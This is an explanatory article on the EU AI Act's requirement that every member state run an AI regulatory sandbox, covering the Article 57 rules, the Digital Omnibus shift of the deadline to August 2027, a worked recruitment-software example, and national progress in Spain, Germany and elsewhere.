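# The EU AI Act's requirement that every member state have an AI regulatory sandbox, and its August 2026 deadline

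## What is an AI regulatory sandbox?

An AI regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which companies develop and test AI systems with a regulator's guidance. Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one running by 2 August 2027. The deadline was originally a year earlier, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved it.

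The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The last stage comes in 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service (EPRS) updated in October 2026. The Act regulates AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans some practices, imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems and imposes few or no duties on most others.

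Most of those duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, whether for payment or for free. Article 2, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers providers from outside the EU that place systems on the EU market. A prospective provider is one that plans to place a system on that market.

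A competent authority is the public body that a member state puts in charge of applying the Act. It may be a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems once they are on sale, or a notifying authority, which designates and monitors the independent assessors known as notified bodies. In *From Blueprint to Reality*, a Vrije Universiteit Brussel study of the sandbox rules, Nathan Genicot (2024) considers market surveillance authorities better suited to host a sandbox, because advising companies on compliance is close to their existing work.

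An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it is part of. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include recruitment. AI is also high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product, such as a lift, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess. According to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, providers of Annex III systems must meet the high-risk requirements from 2 December 2027. Providers whose AI is built into regulated products must meet them from 2 August 2028.

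### The definition, phrase by phrase

An AI regulatory sandbox is a framework in which a company works on a new AI system for a limited time, following an agreed plan, while an authority supervises. Article 3(55) of the EU AI Act defines the term, and Article 58 contains the rules on how a sandbox works.

The AI Act's definition opens with "a controlled framework set up by a competent authority". The Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, explains in *AI regulatory sandboxes* that the framework may be physical, digital or a mixture. A company's own test laboratory doesn't qualify, because a competent authority must set up the sandbox.

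The framework gives providers and prospective providers "the possibility to develop, train, validate and test" a system, so joining is voluntary. A company can join with a half-built model because the framework covers every stage before release. Under Article 57, the work takes place before the system goes on the market or into service. Testing may happen "where appropriate in real-world conditions", meaning with real people outside the laboratory, if the company and the authority agree to it.

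The system must also be "innovative", a word that can be read narrowly or broadly. The Commission gave some guidance in its implementing act of 10 November 2026, a set of detailed rules adopted under the AI Act. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian website about EU law, reproduces the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. Under these recitals, a system can qualify by using new technology, applying existing technology in a new field, or offering a new way to comply with the law or protect fundamental rights. This interpretation is broad enough that a company using an off-the-shelf language model could qualify.

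Under Article 58, "for a limited time" means a period that suits the complexity and scale of the project, not a set number of months, and the authority may extend it. "Under regulatory supervision" means the authority keeps its ordinary powers over the company throughout.

The definition does not mention high-risk systems, and any provider who meets the selection criteria may apply. Genicot still expects makers of high-risk systems to be the main users, because they have most of the obligations that a sandbox can help with.

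In computing, a sandbox is a separate virtual environment where a program can run without risk of damage to other systems. A regulatory sandbox does not have to isolate the AI system technically. A written plan and a supervisor set its limits, and the system may run on the company's own servers throughout. Genicot reviewed the sandboxes that data protection authorities had created before the AI Act and found that none supplied technical infrastructure. The recitals on Europalov's page encourage authorities to offer test facilities or refer companies to them, but do not require it.

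### From British finance to the AI Act

Regulatory sandboxes began with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, which used them to promote new financial technology. Many of the participants were start-ups working on products such as cross-border payments and automated claims processing. Tristan Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (EPRS, 2026) dates the beginning of regulatory sandboxes to 2016, while Genicot gives 2015, the year the regulator published its paper on the idea.

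Financial regulators elsewhere copied the British scheme, and the idea then spread to other sectors. Energy regulators used it for smart meters and electricity storage, and transport authorities used it for drones and self-driving vehicles. Many of these programmes offered companies temporary relief from particular rules as well as advice. The Council of the EU still describes sandboxes in general as allowing temporary exemptions, according to a 4 December statement reported in The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The AI Act, as Genicot points out, does not explicitly provide for exemptions from its requirements, and its sandboxes focus much more on guidance.

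The European Parliament had called for regulatory sandboxes in several resolutions from 2019 on, and the Commission included them in its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. Most of the evidence that they work comes from finance. Marcelin cites studies suggesting that sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment in financial technology, and a 2020 OECD report that found they may help regulators and new companies talk to each other. A World Bank report on the same sector confirmed the benefits but warned that extra administrative work and a lack of resources could outweigh them.

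It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. Regulators choose which companies enter a sandbox, and those companies might have attracted investors anyway. Financial companies also often need a licence before they can serve customers, so a sandbox that lets them start early is very useful. Most providers of high-risk AI need no licence and assess their own systems before selling them, so a sandbox can mainly help them understand what the law requires. The World Bank's warning applies more readily to AI, because an understaffed authority will give slow advice in any sector. Article 57 requires member states to allocate "sufficient resources" but doesn't specify an amount.

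### Applying

In a hypothetical example, a twelve-person start-up has written software that reads CVs and ranks applicants for shop jobs. The software is high-risk because it is for recruitment, and the start-up is a prospective provider because the software is not yet on sale. The start-up trained the model on ten years of a retail chain's hiring decisions and does not know whether such data can meet the Act's requirements.

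The start-up applies to its national sandbox. Article 58 allows joint applications with deployers, the organisations that will use a system, so the retail chain joins the application. The selection criteria must be transparent and fair. According to the recitals that Europalov reproduces, the authority considers whether the system is innovative, what legal or practical problem the project raises, how much regulators and the wider sector could learn from it, how it would benefit the public, and how mature the proposal is. The authority may also consider its own capacity. The question about old hiring data helps the start-up's application because other makers of recruitment software would also like to know the answer.

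Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) get priority if they meet the criteria and have a registered office or branch in the EU. An authority may also focus on certain sectors for a time, so it may reject a good application from another sector. The authority must give reasons for a rejection, and the applicant can appeal under the ordinary rules for administrative decisions.

The authority must tell applicants its decision within three months, which will leave some companies little time. If the start-up applied on 2 August 2027 to a sandbox that opened that day, it might not get an answer until 2 November, one month before the high-risk requirements begin to apply to recruitment software.

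Access to a sandbox is free for SMEs, except that the authority may recover "exceptional costs" in a fair and proportionate manner. According to the recitals, the authority should warn the company beforehand. Larger companies may have to pay fees, up to the actual cost of the service.

### The sandbox plan

Once the authority has accepted the start-up, the two write a sandbox plan together. The Act defines this as a document that describes the objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements of the work. The plan limits what the company may try and sets the safeguards it must follow.

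The start-up's plan might be to test for six months whether the software ranks equally qualified people equally, whatever their sex or age. For the first four months, the team uses only old applications. In the last two, it tests the software on people applying for jobs at three of the chain's shops, on condition that a human recruiter reads every CV and makes the decision without seeing the ranking.

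In those last two months, the company tests the system in real-world conditions, and Article 58 requires the company and the authority to agree specifically on the terms and safeguards for this testing. Since the Digital Omnibus, any separate plan the Act requires for real-world testing becomes part of the sandbox plan, so the company doesn't have to go through a second procedure. Because CVs are personal data, the national data protection authority also takes part and supervises how the project uses them.

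### Guidance, testing and suspension

During the six months, the authority gives guidance on what the Act requires and how to comply, and helps the company identify risks, "in particular to fundamental rights, health and safety". In the example, officials and engineers go through the training data together. The authority explains what documentation it would expect, and the start-up adds records of where the data came from and who is missing from it. The authority can also direct the company to other services, such as help with technical standards or an outside test facility.

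In the live test, the software gives low rankings to people with gaps in their employment, many of them women who have been raising children. Article 57 requires adequate mitigation of any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The start-up tries two corrections, but neither works. The authority can now suspend the testing, temporarily or permanently, or end the company's participation, and it must inform the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and some AI systems.

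The Article attaches the condition "if no effective mitigation is possible" to this power, but it is unclear whether the condition covers every suspension or only removal from the sandbox. If it covers every suspension, an authority would have to let a test continue while a company looked for a remedy, which seems odd for a provision about serious risks. Here the authority halts the live test, and the start-up goes back to old applications. Five weeks later it has a version that ignores employment gaps and passes the checks in the plan. The authority lets the live test resume and extends the project by two months so the team can finish.

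### Written proof and exit report

At the end, if the company asks, the authority issues written proof of the activities that the company successfully carried out. The authority also writes a longer exit report detailing what happened in the sandbox, the results and the lessons. For the start-up, that would include the failed corrections as well as the one that worked. The report becomes public only if the company and the authority both explicitly agree. The Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states coordinate their work on the Act, may read it with the company's consent.

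The start-up can use both documents as evidence in its conformity assessment, the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take them "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". Article 57 does not define either phrase. According to the recitals on Europalov's page, leaving a sandbox is not an approval to sell the system and creates no presumption that the system conforms to the law.

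The promised faster assessment may help little with recruitment software, because the provider normally carries out the assessment itself, without a notified body. The exit report is more likely to matter later, if a market surveillance authority asks the start-up why it considered its training data good enough. The start-up could then produce an official account of the tests, including the fault they revealed and its repair. The report should also help in other member states, since Article 58 calls for participation in one member state's sandbox to have the same legal effects across the EU. The authority could still examine the software and reach a different conclusion.

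## What must each member state do, and by when?

To meet the deadline of 2 August 2027, a member state can open its own sandbox, set one up with other states or join an existing one. EU bodies may open sandboxes too, but these do not replace the national ones.

### The wording of the duty

A single sentence in Article 57(1) sets out the duty. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) replaced the passage containing that sentence but changed only the date.

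Member states must "ensure that their competent authorities establish" the sandbox, which makes the government responsible for the result even though an authority does the work. A country that has not yet put an authority in charge of the AI Act must do that first.

Article 57 sets the same minimum of one sandbox for Malta as for Germany. It doesn't specify how many companies a sandbox must admit or how many staff it must have, so a very small programme could satisfy the wording.

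The sandbox must be "at national level", so one open only to companies in a single region is not enough. Article 57(2) describes regional and local sandboxes as "additional". It is less clear whether a nationwide sandbox for one sector, such as health, would count. The Commission's implementing act lets an authority temporarily focus on certain sectors, but a permanent restriction would be hard to defend because most companies the Act regulates could never use the sandbox.

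National sandboxes don't yet have to cover high-risk AI in cars, aircraft and some other products with their own EU safety laws. Under Article 2(2), the sandbox rules apply to these products only to the extent that those laws have incorporated the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Omnibus moved machinery into this group, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to align the machinery rules with those requirements.

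The Act does not define "operational". Since authorities must "establish" a sandbox that is also "operational", a decree naming the host authority is probably not enough. "Operational" most naturally means that companies can apply and staff are available to deal with them. A company probably doesn't have to be in the sandbox already on 2 August 2027, because an authority can't control when good applications arrive.

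### Ways to comply

The simplest way to comply is for a state to open its own sandbox. The authority then chooses the companies, works in its own language and doesn't depend on anyone else's timetable, but the state has to provide all the staff and money.

A state can also set up a sandbox jointly with other member states, which might suit small neighbours with few AI companies. An earlier draft of the Omnibus would have obliged national authorities and the AI Office to support joint sandboxes, but the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws, changed "shall" to "may", making that support optional. Germany saw no need for a legal obligation to cooperate across borders, according to the Council's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of governments' remarks from February.

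The last option is to join an existing sandbox, provided this gives the state "an equivalent level of national coverage". A small state that joined a larger neighbour's sandbox would seem to meet this condition if its companies could apply on the same terms as local ones, but not if the neighbour kept most of the places for its own companies. Article 57 has no procedure for checking this in advance, so a state that chose a weak arrangement might learn only after the deadline that the Commission considered it inadequate.

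The provision refers only to "an existing sandbox", so a government might try to save work by relying on one that its financial regulator or data protection authority already runs. The argument for this is weak unless the sandbox also offers guidance on the AI Act. Article 57(4) treats sandboxes under other laws as separate programmes that the AI authorities must cooperate with.

### Optional sandboxes

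States may open regional and local sandboxes in addition to the national one. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, may open a sandbox for the EU's own institutions.

The Omnibus also allows the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox, under a new paragraph 3a. It would be for the systems that the AI Office supervises itself under Article 75(1). These include systems built on a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many different tasks) if the same company or corporate group developed both, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its underlying model. The AI Office also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

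National authorities still supervise general-purpose AI systems if they are used in regulated products, critical infrastructure or the courts, and in some cases if police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide them. The start-up with the recruitment software would normally stay with its national sandbox, even if it had built the software on another company's model.

The AI Office would have to give priority to SMEs and small mid-caps (companies that have outgrown the SME definition). Few small companies train general-purpose models, so the priority may matter more to those whose AI is part of another company's platform.

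The AI Office doesn't have to open a sandbox, so the systems it supervises could be left without one. Paragraph 3a preserves the states' right to run sandboxes for systems "under their supervision", but Article 75(1) gives the AI Office sole supervision of the systems it covers. In February 2026 Italy suggested adding a sentence saying that testing of such systems would start only when the EU sandbox was operational. The final law doesn't include that sentence, so it is unclear whether a national sandbox may accept these systems until the EU sandbox opens. A state couldn't meet its duty through the AI Office's sandbox, which would be closed to most of the state's companies.

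### Duties that come with a sandbox

A state must also make sure that its authorities devote enough resources to the sandbox to comply "effectively and in a timely manner". The Commission would therefore have grounds to object if a sandbox opened on time but without staff to run it.

Besides the data protection authority, the sandbox authority must involve any other regulator whose field is relevant to a project. A medical project, for example, might involve the regulator for medical devices. Each regulator supervises only the parts of the project that fall within its powers.

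The authority must inform the AI Office and the European Artificial Intelligence Board when it has established a sandbox. The AI Office keeps a public list of planned and existing sandboxes. The authority must report to both bodies every year, starting one year after the sandbox opens, and again when it closes. If a sandbox opened on 2 August 2027, annual reporting would start on 2 August 2028. Under the amended Article 57, the reports cover results, incidents, lessons and recommendations, including possible changes to the AI Act. The authority must publish the reports or abstracts of them online. Publishing only abstracts could limit what other companies learn.

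Authorities may not impose administrative fines on a prospective provider for infringing the AI Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and follows their guidance in good faith. This protection extends to other laws if the authorities responsible for them took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance. The provider remains liable for any damage its experiment causes to other people.

### How the deadline moved

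The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Adoption of the legislative act*. It proposed delaying the high-risk requirements by up to 16 months but left the sandbox deadline at 2 August 2026. The Council's February 2026 draft also kept that deadline.

In its comments on that draft, Hungary asked for a later sandbox deadline. It argued that sandboxes would mainly serve companies with high-risk systems, and that these companies could use them properly only once the high-risk requirements applied and technical standards had clarified them. The original Act had set the same date for the sandboxes and the high-risk requirements, so Hungary wanted to move the sandbox deadline to 2 December 2027, the proposed new date for the first of those requirements. Italy suggested the same date.

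Cyprus, which was chairing the Council's negotiations, adopted the idea within days. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory note on the third compromise text* (2026), dated 6 March, lists 2 December 2027 as the new deadline, and that date became part of the Council's negotiating position later that month. Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Council's and Parliament's positions, mentions a sandbox delay only in the Council's position.

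Negotiators for the two institutions reached a deal on 7 May. It moves the sandbox deadline to 2 August 2027, according to EACCNY's *AI*, a transatlantic chamber of commerce's repost of the Council's statement. The new date is a year after the original and four months before the one the Council wanted, so it looks like a compromise.

Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, and the EU published it in its Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Until then, the 2026 deadline still applied, so a government that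 slowed its preparations after the May deal took a small risk.

### Why the date changed

None of the 47 recitals in the amending law explains the new sandbox deadline. Recitals 23 to 26 give reasons for other changes, such as the AI Office's sandbox and the wider scope for real-world testing. Recital 40 explains that the high-risk requirements were delayed because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were late.

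The Council's statements on its March position, the May deal and the June approval give the sandbox date but no reason for it. The June statement is on the EU diplomatic service's website as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. According to the summary of Parliament's vote, the law postpones parts of the Act so that standards and support measures will be ready, but the summary lists only the high-risk dates under this general explanation.

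Delays in setting up national authorities are probably part of the reason, since a state can't open a sandbox without an authority. Hungary gave a reason, but it doesn't fit the final date, because Hungary wanted sandboxes due on the day the first high-risk requirements began. A good argument against Hungary's view is that a company can usually change its design more cheaply before the requirements apply than afterwards.

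### The sandbox deadline and the high-risk dates

The Omnibus delayed the sandbox deadline by one year. It also delayed the high-risk rules, by 16 months for Annex III uses and by one year for regulated products.

| What must happen | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Every member state has a working sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk requirements begin for Annex III uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
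| High-risk requirements begin for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the original dates, a maker of recruitment software might have got access to a sandbox only on the day it had to comply. It now has at least four months between the two, which is still too short for a six-month project like the one in the earlier example, even if the authority admitted the company on the first day. These companies need a sandbox that opens earlier than the law requires. For makers of regulated products, the gap is still a year, which should be enough for many projects.

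Some companies may have a reason to avoid the sandbox. If a high-risk system is lawfully on the market before the requirements begin, the provider can usually keep selling it without meeting them until it significantly changes the system's design, according to recital 39 of the Omnibus. A start-up with nearly finished software might gain more from making its first sale in November 2027 than from spending that autumn in a sandbox. The advantage may be brief, since developers change most software often and a significant change would trigger the full requirements.

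### The Commission's implementing act

Article 58 requires the Commission to adopt detailed rules so that sandboxes do not differ too much between countries. The rules must set common principles for selecting companies, for procedures from application to exit, and for terms of participation. Sweden suggested that the Commission adopt them only "where necessary and within existing resources", but the final law omits this condition.

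The Omnibus added governance, including the role of data protection authorities, to the list of subjects for the implementing act. The Commission had published a draft of the act in December 2025, and Ireland had asked in February 2026 how the act would deal with data protection questions. The European Data Protection Supervisor commented on the draft in March 2026.

The Commission adopted the implementing act on 10 November 2026. Article 58 sets no deadline for its adoption. Under the old sandbox deadline, member states would have had to open their sandboxes three months before the final rules existed. They now have almost nine months from the adoption of the rules to open them. States that opened a sandbox early may have to adjust their selection criteria or procedures. The implementing act cannot change the deadline or the ways of meeting it, because the AI Act itself sets both.

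### If a state misses the deadline

The AI Act doesn't provide for fines against a state that has no sandbox. Article 99 requires member states to set penalties for infringements "by operators", which means providers, deployers, importers and other businesses that deal with AI systems. To act against a state, the Commission would have to use the ordinary infringement procedure in the EU treaties.

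The procedure begins with a letter of formal notice, and the state usually has two months to reply. If the Commission isn't satisfied, it sends a reasoned opinion, which explains the breach and sets a deadline for ending it. After that, it can take the state to the EU's Court of Justice. A first judgment normally only establishes that the state has broken the law. If the state still does nothing, the Commission can return to the Court and ask for a lump sum, a recurring penalty payment or both. The treaties allow fines in a first judgment only when a state fails to report how it has put a directive into national law, so this exception doesn't cover the AI Act, which is a regulation.

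The Commission decides whether to start a case, and a full one can take years. A state that was a few months late would probably have its sandbox running before the Court heard the case. The AI Office's public list of sandboxes may put more pressure on a late state, because anyone can check which countries are missing.

Governments still seem to take infringement proceedings seriously. In February 2026 Germany asked for more time to decide on national supervisory structures or, failing that, a standstill period before such proceedings. Ireland wanted the Council to consider the idea further. Germany's request concerned delays in setting up authorities, not sandboxes, and the recitals of the final law don't mention a standstill.

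A company could in theory sue the state for damages. EU law allows this if the rule the state broke was meant to give individuals rights, the breach was sufficiently serious, and the breach directly caused the company's loss. The claim would probably fail, because Article 57 does not entitle any company to a place in a sandbox, and the company would have to prove that the authority would have selected it.

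## How far have the member states got?

Spain opened a pilot sandbox for the AI Act in 2025. Most other states had published no detailed plans by then, according to the most widely quoted count, which is now well over a year old.

### Ahern's count

By June 2025, only Spain had a sandbox running. Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland were actively preparing one, and Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had announced that they would. The other member states had published no detailed plans. These findings come from Deirdre Ahern's *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), which relies on what national authorities and legal practitioners had made public.

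These figures add up to only 26 of the EU's 27 member states because Ahern does not place Greece in any group. Marcelin repeats the figures alongside the total of 27 without mentioning the omission.

A state without published plans may still have been working on a sandbox. Germany is one of the 16 states without published plans, but three German authorities had begun simulating a sandbox in May 2025. Ahern acknowledges that some of the 16 governments may have been waiting for guidance from the European Artificial Intelligence Board. The count is therefore better evidence of what governments had announced than of how much work they had done.

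Ahern suggests that experience with financial sandboxes helped the early movers. Eight of the ten states with an AI sandbox or clear plans for one had run a financial sandbox, compared with ten of the 16 without published plans, but with so few countries that difference could easily be chance. The paper gives the figures as seven of nine and eight of 16, because it miscounts the first group and counts Estonia and Sweden as having had no financial sandbox, although its own list includes them.

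Ahern found no sign that any states were planning a joint sandbox.

### What official documents show

For five states, Ahern cites government or agency publications. Germany has since passed a law.

| State | Responsible authority | Legal basis | Status | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | AESIA, the AI supervisory agency | Royal Decree 817/2023 | Pilot testing since April 2025 | Ahern, June 2025 |
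| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur | Law of 22 July 2026 | Simulation finished, real sandbox planned | Bundesgesetzblatt, July 2026 |
| Lithuania | Innovation Agency and Communications Regulatory Authority | Rules amended in early 2025 | In preparation | Ahern, June 2025 |
| Poland | Not named | Draft law, revised February 2025 | In preparation | Ahern, June 2025 |
| Czechia | Czech Standards Agency | Not named | Planned | Ahern, June 2025 |
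| Luxembourg | Not named | Law promised | Planned | Ahern, June 2025 |

The entries from 2025 may well be out of date, and the status of most of the other 21 states in December 2026 is unclear. Finland, for example, expected its sandbox rules to be in force by 1 February 2026, with the transport and communications agency Traficom in charge. Latvia passed an enabling law in 2025 and planned to put the sandbox under its National AI Centre. Either country could have opened a sandbox since.

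The AI Office's public list includes planned sandboxes, so a state's appearance on it doesn't prove that companies can apply to a sandbox there.

### Spain

Spain issued its sandbox decree in 2023, a year before the EU adopted the AI Act. The government and the Commission had jointly presented the idea of a pilot in 2022. The first call for high-risk systems ran from late December 2024 to 30 January 2025 and drew 44 applications, of which Spain accepted 12. Testing began on 3 April, about nine weeks after the call closed and well within the three-month limit for decisions.

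The organisers wanted projects from a mix of sectors so that as many industries as possible could learn from the results. They admitted a credit-scoring tool, a facial recognition system, an early warning system for incidents in crowds, and software that protects data flows in electricity distribution. Another project checks job applications against the requirements of the job. The data protection agency and the medicines regulator also take part.

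Ahern worries that companies may avoid AI sandboxes because they would have to show trade secrets and unfinished work to a regulator. Spain promises in its rules to keep business secrets and data permanently confidential, and it received almost four applications for every place. That demand is encouraging, although the programme was the first of its kind and may have attracted companies that wanted publicity.

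Marcelin reports that in December 2025 AESIA published guidelines on complying with the AI Act, based on experience from the sandbox. Anyone can read them, so they could help many more companies than the 12 in the sandbox.

It is debatable whether Spain's sandbox already counts as an Article 57 sandbox. It has a legal basis, a supervising authority and real companies, so it comes much closer than a simulation. But Spain designed it before the AI Act's final text and the Commission's implementing act existed, and Ahern warns that early schemes may need changes and could end up being called only pilots. The first call was also limited to high-risk systems, whereas Article 57 covers innovative AI systems generally.

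To be sure of complying in August 2027, Spain would need to accept applications from other kinds of provider and bring its procedures into line with the implementing act. It might also have trouble showing that a programme is "operational" when it opens for five weeks and then closes for a long period, even if the first participants are still testing.

### Germany

In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal data protection commissioner and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse ran a pilot simulation of a sandbox from May 2025 to March 2026, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026). They used two start-ups' medical AI projects to work through the steps that a real sandbox would involve.

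The main product was a roadmap explaining how the AI Act and the EU's Medical Devices Regulation apply together to a device containing high-risk AI. This is useful because a company may understand each law separately but not know how to satisfy both. The authorities also concluded that a sandbox should choose projects that raise unanswered legal questions and should adjust its supervision to each system's maturity.

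The pilot does not satisfy Article 57. In May 2026 the Bundesnetzagentur's page on sandboxes described the simulation and an EU pilot project, but no national sandbox that companies could join.

Germany also needed a law to put an authority in charge. Every state had to designate its authorities by 2 August 2025, as the government acknowledged in its bill, which the Bundestag published. Section 13 of the draft required the Bundesnetzagentur to set up at least one sandbox by 2 August 2026, according to comments by the industry association KI Bundesverband (2026). The final law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), is dated 22 July 2026 and appeared in the federal law gazette on 28 July, almost a year after the deadline for designating authorities and five days before the draft's sandbox deadline. By then the EU had already moved its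 own sandbox deadline.

The law makes the Bundesnetzagentur the default market surveillance authority, with many exceptions. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI that banks and insurers use in their regulated business. Product regulators cover AI in the products they already regulate, and the federal states supervise their own public bodies. A bank that wanted to test a credit-scoring system would therefore need advice from BaFin as well as from the sandbox's host. The law creates a coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur to help the authorities reach consistent answers.

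Germany's sandbox still needs staff and an application process before it counts as operational. The simulation should make these easier to set up, because the three authorities have already rehearsed the procedure.

### Denmark

*AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches*, a tracker from the non-profit Future of Life Institute dated May 2025, gives Denmark as an example of a state with an operational sandbox. In Ahern's data from a month later, however, Denmark is among the states with no detailed plans.

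The two probably disagree about what counts as an AI sandbox. Ahern also says the Danish data protection authority has valuable experience running a sandbox for AI projects that raise questions under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Such a sandbox is narrower than one under Article 57. The authority could tell the recruitment start-up whether training a model on old job applications is lawful, but the start-up would still need advice on the AI Act's rules for documentation and human oversight.

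Denmark could build on this scheme, but a competent authority under the AI Act would have to run it and give guidance on that Act, and participants would have to be able to get the written proof and exit report that Article 57 provides for. A data protection authority may fill this role if the state has made it a competent authority.

France and Sweden have experience with data protection sandboxes, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes and AI innovation in Europe*, while some states have never designed or joined any sandbox. Malta has had a "technology assurance sandbox" since 2022, which Ahern considers well suited to the AI Act's requirements.

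### Greece

Greece legislated at about the same time as Germany. On 9 July 2026 a parliamentary committee began discussing a bill that named the authorities, set fines and covered a regulatory sandbox, according to the Greek technology site Techmaniacs (2026). Parliament had passed it by 18 July, the news site Sofokleousin (2026) reported.

The law removes one obstacle, but the authority still has to hire or reassign staff, publish selection criteria and open applications. According to Ahern, Greece already had a sandbox for financial technology in 2024, so it has some experience with sandboxes.

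Both parliaments acted just before 2 August 2026, when much of the AI Act was originally due to apply. The old timetable seems to have prompted governments to pass laws, but it did not lead them to open sandboxes.

### Causes of delay

The lack of a national law looks like the main cause of delay in Germany and Greece. But countries can prepare before they pass one, as Germany did when it rehearsed for ten months. Spain started under its own decree.

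Staff and money are harder to judge from outside. Ahern notes that financial sandboxes have needed a lot of close supervision, and that an AI sandbox also needs people who understand product safety, fundamental rights and the technology. The German simulation supports this, as three authorities spent ten months on two cases. A simulation meant to teach officials the procedure will be slow, but even at five times that speed, the same team would handle only about a dozen companies a year. Spain took 12, although its wish for variety may have limited the number as much as its staffing did.

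The third explanation is that the Commission was late with its common rules. Ahern and Marcelin both complain that states had to design their sandboxes without them. A cautious government might reasonably have waited rather than risk having to redo its procedures. But Spain opened its sandbox without the rules, and Germany and Greece would have lacked a national law until July 2026 even if the Commission had been quicker. The late rules probably explain only part of the delay. The Commission adopted its implementing act in November 2026, so states can no longer give this reason for waiting.

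Technical standards for high-risk AI were late as well. A sandbox can operate without them, but its staff then have to interpret the Act's general requirements themselves, and a later standard might contradict their advice.

Ahern foresaw in 2025 that the EU might postpone parts of the Act, and argued that states should not slow down in the hope of a delay. This was good advice, because the extra year is enough to recruit a team and run a trial round, but perhaps not enough for a government that still has to pass a law first.

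### EUSAiR

The EU's Digital Europe programme funds a two-year project, EU Regulatory Sandboxes for AI (EUSAiR), to help states with these problems. The project works with the AI Office on common procedures, training for authorities and cooperation between countries. Its coordinator is at the University of Bologna.

EUSAiR scheduled pilots from October 2025 to June 2026 in which companies could test AI systems in real or simulated environments, with expert advice on the AI Act. Companies of any size or sector could apply, and the project had room for 90 cases, more than seven times as many as Spain's first round. That figure was a maximum, so it doesn't show how many companies took part. The pilots don't fulfil any member state's duty to have a sandbox, because a project is not a competent authority and cannot give companies the legal protection available under Article 57.

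The project has also supported work on how to run a sandbox. *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), a policy note from the CybeRights Center in Florence, came out of a workshop in Brussels in May 2026. Contributors recommended that each sandbox have one authority in charge and a network of contacts at the other regulators, set up before the first company joins. The regulators might meet monthly, but they would not all have to attend every meeting with a company. This seems sensible for a country like Germany, where many bodies share supervision.

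The note also asks authorities to record failures. One contributor objected to calling sandboxes "laboratories", because they usually have no hypothesis and no reproducible method. On this view, it matters more that each project identifies the legal problem it is supposed to clarify, that officials have the time and expertise to investigate it, and that someone in Brussels acts on what the officials learn.

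### Would companies choose the most lenient sandbox?

Because participation is supposed to have the same legal effects throughout the EU, a company might look for the least demanding authority, then use that authority's exit report everywhere. Ahern calls this "sandbox arbitrage" and compares it to the uneven application of the GDPR. Marcelin adds that differences in funding could have the same result, because an understaffed authority may be less thorough without intending to be lenient.

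A lenient sandbox offers less than it might seem, since a regulator in another country could still find the system unlawful. Ahern lists the lack of exemptions and of any presumption of conformity as reasons why companies might not use a sandbox. If the benefits are too small to attract companies, they are probably also too small to make many of them look for the most lenient sandbox.

The protection from fines is the best reason to think that some companies would seek out a lenient authority. A company is protected only if it follows the authority's guidance, so lenient guidance benefits it more than strict guidance. An authority could also decide that a system is not high-risk, which would spare the company most of the Act's duties if other regulators agreed.

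Ahern accepts that some competition between sandboxes may improve them. A company might choose a foreign sandbox because it answers quickly or has experts in medical devices, rather than to escape the rules.

The Commission's implementing act is the strongest response so far because its common rules on selection and procedure are binding. But the rules can't guarantee that two officials will give the same advice about the same training data. For that, authorities would have to compare cases through the European Artificial Intelligence Board and share exit reports, and companies may refuse to let their reports be shared.

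Some participants in the Brussels workshop wanted a single AI office in each country to reduce regulatory arbitrage. A single office would help where several authorities in one country give conflicting advice, but the 27 national offices could still differ from one another.

The Council of the EU has also agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes in all fields (The Brussels Times, 4 December 2026). They call for clear conditions on eligibility, liability and confidentiality, procedures for stopping harmful experiments, and joint guidance on evaluating results. States are only invited to apply them, and a recommendation gives the Commission little to use against an authority that is too lenient now. Divissenko (2026) argues in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* that the Commission's September proposal for these principles could still help to build a shared European culture of innovation,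 and that may happen over time.

There is no good evidence yet on how companies will choose between sandboxes, because only Spain's was running in Ahern's count. The first real test will come when several states are accepting applications and regulators in other states begin to receive their exit reports.

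## Which common claims about the requirement are wrong?

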